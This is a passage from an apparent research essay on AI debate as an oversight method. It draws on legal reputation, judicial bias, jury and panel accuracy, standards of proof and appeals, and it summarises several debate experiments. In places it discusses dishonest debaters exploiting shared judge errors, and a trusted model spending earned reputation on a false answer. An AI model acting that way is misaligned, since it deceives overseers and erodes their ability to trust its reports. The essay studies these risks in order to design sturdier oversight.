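The fraction δ / (1 − δ) is the total discounted value of all later cases. With a detection probability of 30%, it must be at least 0.45 / (0.30 × 0.05), or 30, so δ must be at least 30/31, or about 0.97. To meet this threshold, an advocate who values future wins as much as present ones, but may stop practising after any case, must expect at least 30 more cases.

| Situation | Discount factor needed |
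|---|---|
| 30% detection, loss of 0.05 in every later case | 0.97 |
| Detection rises to 60% | 0.94 |
| Only one later judge in three hears about the lie | 0.99 |
| Judges forgive the lie after 20 cases | No discount factor is enough |

The third row shows how a large legal market weakens deterrence. In the last row, the expected loss is at most 0.30 of a win even if the advocate doesn't discount the future.

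The formula also assumes that the advocate has credibility to lose. An advocate whom judges already distrust loses little by lying again. Deterrence can also fail if everybody knows which case will be the last. A lawyer has no reputation to protect in that case, so a judge won't trust her then, whatever she did before. She therefore has nothing to protect in the case before it either, and so on back to the first. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* makes the same argument about a chain store that tries to frighten off competitors in 20 towns. But Gilson and Mnookin point to research in which players cooperate despite knowing when the game will end, provided there are enough rounds and they believe that a few people always cooperate.

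### Why repetition changes nothing in the original debate game

Irving and colleagues considered whether debaters might behave differently if they remembered earlier debates. They concluded that such memory would not change the best way to play, because debate is zero-sum.

In Gilson and Mnookin's game, a litigant can punish the other side later by refusing to cooperate, which costs the other side $15. A debater can't punish an opponent this way because he has no cooperation to withdraw. Suppose Bob threatens to argue harder in future debates unless Alice goes easy on him today. If he already argues as well as possible, he can't carry out the threat, and any change in how he argues could only help her. Alice can therefore do at least as well by treating each debate as a separate game.

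This argument concerns the debaters' memory, but a lawyer's reputation depends on the judge's. If the judge discounts Alice's claims tomorrow because she lied today, the debates are no longer separate games. The series is still zero-sum, but a lie that is Alice's best move in one debate may be a bad move over the series.

For reputation to deter false statements, the judge would have to be able to identify each debater and have a reliable record of its past false statements, so someone would have to check statements after the verdict. Training would also have to reward debaters for results across many debates. In the original game, only the current debate counts (a discount factor of zero), so no future loss could deter a debater.

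### Rankings that measure persuasion

Debate researchers keep records of past performance, but they track who persuades judges. Michael and colleagues kept separate leaderboards for judges, debaters arguing for the correct answer, and debaters arguing for the incorrect answer. Debaters scored by persuading the judge, so someone could top the third leaderboard by being the best at misleading judges. Participants couldn't see one another's identities until they had finished a debate and filled in a feedback form. Anonymity made sense in an experiment on whether arguments lead judges to the truth, but it prevented judges from holding a debater's past lies against them.

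Khan and colleagues rated their AI debaters with the Elo system, which chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64% of the time. The overall rating measures only persuasiveness, but the researchers also used the known answers to rate each debater separately on arguing the correct and the incorrect side. If a model's rating is 100 points higher on the correct side, the judge should pick the right answer in about 64% of debates between two copies of it. This helps a designer decide whether to trust the protocol, but not a judge who has to decide which copy to believe.

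A judge who saw the overall ratings might even do worse. Debaters in both experiments were assigned their answers, so a persuasive debater was no more likely than a weak one to be on the right side. A useful record would have to show how many of a debater's factual statements turned out to be false.

### When both sides have the same record

In self-play, both debaters are copies of the same model, so they share the same record of false statements. If an accurate record shows that the model has said something false in 10% of its past debates, the judge can demand evidence from both copies but can't use the record to prefer one over the other.

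Two different models would have different records, though they might also differ in skill. If one makes false statements ten times as often as the other, the judge has good reason to doubt its unsupported claims. But as long as the designer assigns the answers at random, a model's record is not evidence that its assigned answer is wrong.

A model's record of correct answers is more useful when models choose their own answers. Suppose one model that is right 90% of the time answers "yes", while two that are each right 60% of the time answer "no". If "yes" and "no" were initially equally likely and the models make mistakes independently, the odds in favour of "yes" are 9 to 2.25, which means it has an 80% chance of being correct. A majority vote would choose "no". Models with similar training tend to share mistakes, so a real system should give such calculations less weight.

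In their September 2026 paper, Holland and colleagues describe a related idea of giving less weight to debaters who persistently depart from human judgement. But the check they analyse covers only recent steps within a single debate. A debater who fails it loses that debate but starts the next one with a clean record. The work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how a judge would use a reputation built up over many debates.

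### How training differs from reputation

A judge who catches a lawyer lying knows to be careful with that lawyer in later cases, though the lawyer may be just as willing to lie again. Penalising an AI debater for lying during training changes the debater itself, and the judge may learn nothing. Training can therefore discourage lying even in a model that never considers future debates, whereas reputation influences only a debater that cares about them.

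Training also makes old records less reliable. If a developer updates a model after 1,000 debates, its record describes the old version, and the new one may lie more or less often. A record is most informative about a model that has stopped changing and is answering the same kinds of questions as before.

### Earning trust in order to spend it

Gilson and Mnookin warn that a lawyer may treat a reputation "as bait rather than as bond". The danger is greatest when cases differ in importance. With a discount factor of 0.97 and the earlier figures, a debater whose lie was certain to be detected afterwards would lose credibility worth about 1.6 ordinary wins. If one debate matters ten times as much as the others, the same lie gains 4.5 ordinary wins, so reputation couldn't deter it even with certain detection.

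Trust also makes the lie more effective. In the vote among three models, the most trusted one can give a false answer and outvote two honest ones. A model could build this influence deliberately only if it planned across debates, which training on one debate at a time doesn't directly reward. But a similar failure can happen without planning if people can check only the easy questions, because a model may earn an excellent record on those and then be wrong, or misleading, on the hard ones.

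Replacement creates another problem. A model that expects to be replaced next week has less reason to protect its reputation, like a lawyer in her last trial. Gilson and Mnookin doubt that this matters much for lawyers, because they think a lifetime of cooperating leads lawyers to see themselves as cooperative. We shouldn't assume the same of an AI model. Gilson and Mnookin also mention a group of medieval traders who held sons responsible for their fathers' dealings. A developer could similarly carry a model's record over to its successor, but this would deter only a model that cared how people treated its successor. The record might also describe the successor inaccurately.

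A designer who uses track records should therefore limit how much weight any one model can earn, and base the record on random checks that include hard and important questions. A good record is a reasonable basis for checking routine answers less often, but a poor reason to skip checks when a single false answer could do more damage than the model's future credibility is worth.

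## Choosing and training the judge

A judge can use a debater's track record to decide how far to trust it, but the verdict still depends on the judge. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic problems in which their strongest judge model picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, so better debaters might not have changed those verdicts.

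Courts try to prevent such errors by appointing trained judges and restricting how they decide.

### What legal training adds

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave 167 US federal magistrate judges problems designed to trigger five common errors of judgement. All five affected the judges' decisions, though the judges seemed somewhat less prone than lay people to two. One was framing, where describing the same choice as a gain or a loss changes the decision. The other was the inverse fallacy, which confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if a person is guilty with the chance that the person is guilty given the evidence.

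Their training did not protect them from anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. In one problem, a defendant had admitted causing a serious road accident and the judges only had to set the damages. Half of them first ruled on a frivolous motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them denied the motion. They then awarded $882,000 on average, while judges who never saw the motion awarded $1,249,000, as Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) recount in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*

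In another of their experiments, a woman suing for mental anguish mentioned a similar case she had seen on television. The median award was $6,250 among judges who heard only that, and $50,000 among those who also heard that the television plaintiff had won $415,300. *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) found that even a street address influenced the numbers 563 judges chose.

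A debate judge usually picks one of two answers rather than setting an amount. But many protocols also ask the judge for a probability, and a debater can easily open with an invented one.

Legal training seems to work better against political bias. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave two ambiguous legal problems to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and participants had to decide whether this counted as depositing "junk" or "debris". Half read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing the border illegally, and half read that they were builders working on a border fence, though the law made no distinction between the two.

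Members of the public tended to decide according to their cultural values, and law students were only modestly less biased. The judges and lawyers were not measurably biased. Yet the same judges split along cultural lines when they rated the dangers of climate change and legal marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional experience protects people from this bias only when they are doing the kind of reasoning they trained for. Participants chose their own careers, so people with steadier judgement may also be more likely to become judges.

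A debate judge mostly decides questions of fact, so hiring lawyers to judge debates about climate science would probably not remove political bias. Experience in the subject may help more, but few people have it on the questions developers want to use debate for.

On questions of fact, professional judges and juries usually agree. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in 3,576 American criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in about 78% of the trials. In 19%, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in 3% it convicted someone the judge would have acquitted. In 2005, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues partially replicated the study and found almost the same rate of agreement. Their results suggest that juries understand the evidence much as judges do but demand stronger proof.

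Agreement between judges and juries doesn't show that either was right. If they were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, 78% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. But they heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar could fool both, so the true figure could be lower.

### How researchers have prepared debate judges

In their experiments with human debaters, Michael and colleagues gave judges practice with feedback. They also used logarithmic scoring, which rewards judges for reporting their true confidence. A judge who is 80% sure expects −0.72 points for saying 80%, −0.92 for saying 95% and −0.85 for saying 60%. Judges who see their scores over many debates can learn whether they are too confident, which they could not learn from a simple count of right and wrong verdicts.

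Khan and colleagues selected their judges instead, filtering 30 recruits down to 21 by agreement and the quality of their explanations. This should remove careless people, which matters because inattention was a more common cause of judges' mistakes in debate than in consultancy. But judges selected for agreeing with each other are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy varied less from one human judge to another in debates than in consultancies. Choosing the right judge may therefore matter less when an opponent can point out what the judge has missed.

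Model judges need preparation too, because most models have learned to answer questions directly and may have little practice judging debates. Fine-tuning a judge on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did, can help, but it also teaches the model any mistakes the human judges share. Training on correct answers seems better where they are known, although a judge trained on easy questions may not improve on hard ones.

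### Whether debate corrects a mistaken judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people and eight language models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten technologies and discoveries that few people know well. In one pair, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false claim was that the government funded research into such flights and then decided they were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to pick the false claim. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief of this kind.

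Each person chose a claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater made three speeches of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Among people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group happened to start with unusually poor guesses, and if they had forgotten everything and guessed again, they would have risen to about 50%. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. They started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points from reading it. Neither gain was significant, but all three groups improved.

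Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% before. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

The results for model judges were mixed:

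| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% (significant) |

These models' training data probably included most of the facts, so a debate could add little and might confuse them. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why Khan and colleagues' model judges gained more, since they couldn't have known what was in the hidden story.

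The researchers also instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. GPT-4o then gained 7 points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, both significant. Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing, and the accuracy of the copies with false beliefs fell from 13% to 8%. However, the instructions told models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if they met strong reasons. The results may partly show how each model handles conflicting instructions rather than how well it weighs evidence.

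### Panels that share mistakes

Courts often use several decision-makers so that one person's error doesn't settle the case. Engel describes an experiment in which panels made fewer mistakes than individuals, even when the members didn't confer and the researchers just counted their votes.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each member of a panel is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is more accurate than a single member, and its accuracy improves as the panel grows. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of a panel of seven is right only 29% of the time.

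In the first row of the table below, each debate judge is right 70% of the time. In the second row, each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the dishonest debater uses a trick that fools every judge in a quarter of the debates. In the other debates, each judge is right about 93% of the time. In the last row, training has taught the debater to use the trick in half of all debates.

| Judges' mistakes | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
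|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| One trick fools everyone in a quarter of debates | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| The same trick in half of debates | 47% | 49% | 50% |

However many judges the designer adds, the panel can't do better than 75% in the second row or 50% in the last.

The panel does much better if the three judges have different weaknesses, so that any one trick fools only one of them. Even if the debater uses a trick in every debate, the other two judges are both right 87% of the time and outvote the one who was fooled. A debater that can fit two tricks into one speech would still win.

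Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a similar case in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. By Carro and colleagues' account, they show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. They expect little benefit from enlarging a jury whose members share a bias. They also stress that a jury must withstand the most misleading claims a debater could find, so good results on ordinary claims are not enough.

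Carro and colleagues tested panels of both people and models. They formed the human panels by grouping individual answers and counting votes. Simple majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Both gains were significant, but most of the improvement came from reading the debate. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so weighted voting added only about four points. Discussing the debate for a few minutes did not improve accuracy.

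When the judges were models, no panel method significantly improved on the group's accuracy before the debate, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their discussion reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges who were outnumbered after the debate switched sides 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Even when no consensus was required, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often (26%) than wrong ones (18%).

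Mixing different models reversed that pattern. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. But the same panels had been right 61% of the time before they read the debate, so the whole procedure improved their accuracy by only three points. The mixed judges also had different invented personas, so it is impossible to tell whether the variety of models or of personas helped. The researchers did not test simple voting in mixed panels, which would have been the most direct test of the argument for diverse juries.

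A panel of judges can add little accuracy when its members are alike. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models on marking answers to maths, science and general questions as correct or incorrect. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three 89.61%. Three equally good judges with independent mistakes would have reached about 97%, so these judges must have been wrong on mostly the same answers. One likely reason is that the panels were drawn from the five most accurate judges, which all came from two model families. The judges had the correct answer in front of them, and nobody was trying to mislead them. The overlap could be worse in a debate, where a persuasive speaker can push every judge towards the same error.

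Disagreement within a panel is therefore not a bad sign in itself. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tried an AI jury on 60 debates and treated its low rate of unanimous decisions, 38.3%, as a weakness. Low agreement may mean the judges are careless, but a jury that is always unanimous is no better than one judge.

A designer can check whether judges make errors independently by testing them on questions with known answers and counting how often two judges are both wrong. If each judge is wrong in 30% of debates, two independent judges would both be wrong in 9%. The judges in the second row of the table are both wrong in 25%.

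### Standards of proof, reasons, recusal and appeal

Courts have checks on their judges besides panels. Debate researchers have at least partly tested equivalents of standards of proof and written reasons, but apparently not of recusal or appeal.

A standard of proof says how sure the fact-finder must be, and the burden of proof says which side loses if the fact-finder isn't that sure. If wrongly accepting a claim does harm *a* and wrongly rejecting it does harm *r*, a judge should accept the claim when its probability is above

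a / (a + r).

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in a civil trial. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold rises to about 91%.

If a developer uses verdicts as training rewards, wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly rejecting one, which is a good reason to set a high threshold for acceptance. Model judges also tend to err by accepting too much. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, accepting a wrong solution accounted for at least 70% of judges' errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats.

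A threshold works only if the judge's confidence is accurate. Carro and colleagues' human judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those who reported 85 or more gave only 28% of the verdicts and were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so confidence was informative but too high. A designer who wants verdicts that are right 85% of the time must therefore use questions with known answers to find out how much confidence to require, and must accept that most debates may end without a verdict.

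Professional judges often have to explain their decisions in writing, though jurors usually don't. Engel's survey suggests that the effect on bias depends on when judges give their reasons. One experiment found that judges can use written reasons to rationalise a biased decision afterwards, but in another, giving reasons before deciding reduced bias. Requiring reasons doesn't always help, since the judges who heard about the television award were just as influenced by it when they had to explain their own awards.

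Laddha and colleagues got mixed results when they asked models to reason before giving a verdict. Of the 13 judges they tested both ways, eight marked maths answers more accurately with a one-word verdict, but eight did better on general questions when they reasoned first. One small model's accuracy rose from 71% to 95% on questions about what a pronoun refers to. In debate, the evidence favours reasoning, since the judge in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' training experiment became easier to exploit when they restricted its reasoning.

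Judges recuse themselves, or step aside from a case, when a financial interest, a personal connection or anything else gives people reason to doubt their impartiality. In AI debate, a judge that is a copy of the debaters is the obvious candidate for recusal, because it may believe the same falsehoods. A designer could also excuse judges who already hold a firm opinion on the question, though excusing only those whose opinion is wrong would require knowing the answer. Carro and colleagues' data slightly support excusing judges with firm opinions. People who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more from debate, but the difference was not significant.

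An appeal lets a higher court correct a judge's mistakes. Appeal courts mostly review questions of law and defer to the trial court on the facts, partly because the trial court saw the witnesses. Engel describes an experiment in which the possibility of appeal made decisions more accurate, perhaps because judges dislike being overruled. A model judge would have a similar incentive only if its training penalised verdicts that a reviewer later reversed.

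A second judge of an AI debate can read everything the first one read, so it has no reason to defer to the first. But if it is a copy of the first judge, it will probably make the same mistake. And if appeals carried no penalty, debaters would appeal every loss. It would make more sense to review a random sample of verdicts, plus those on which a panel split, than to let debaters choose, and to let the reviewer read the source that the first judge could not see. Reading the source is too slow for every debate, but doing it for a few can reveal errors that rereading the transcript would not.
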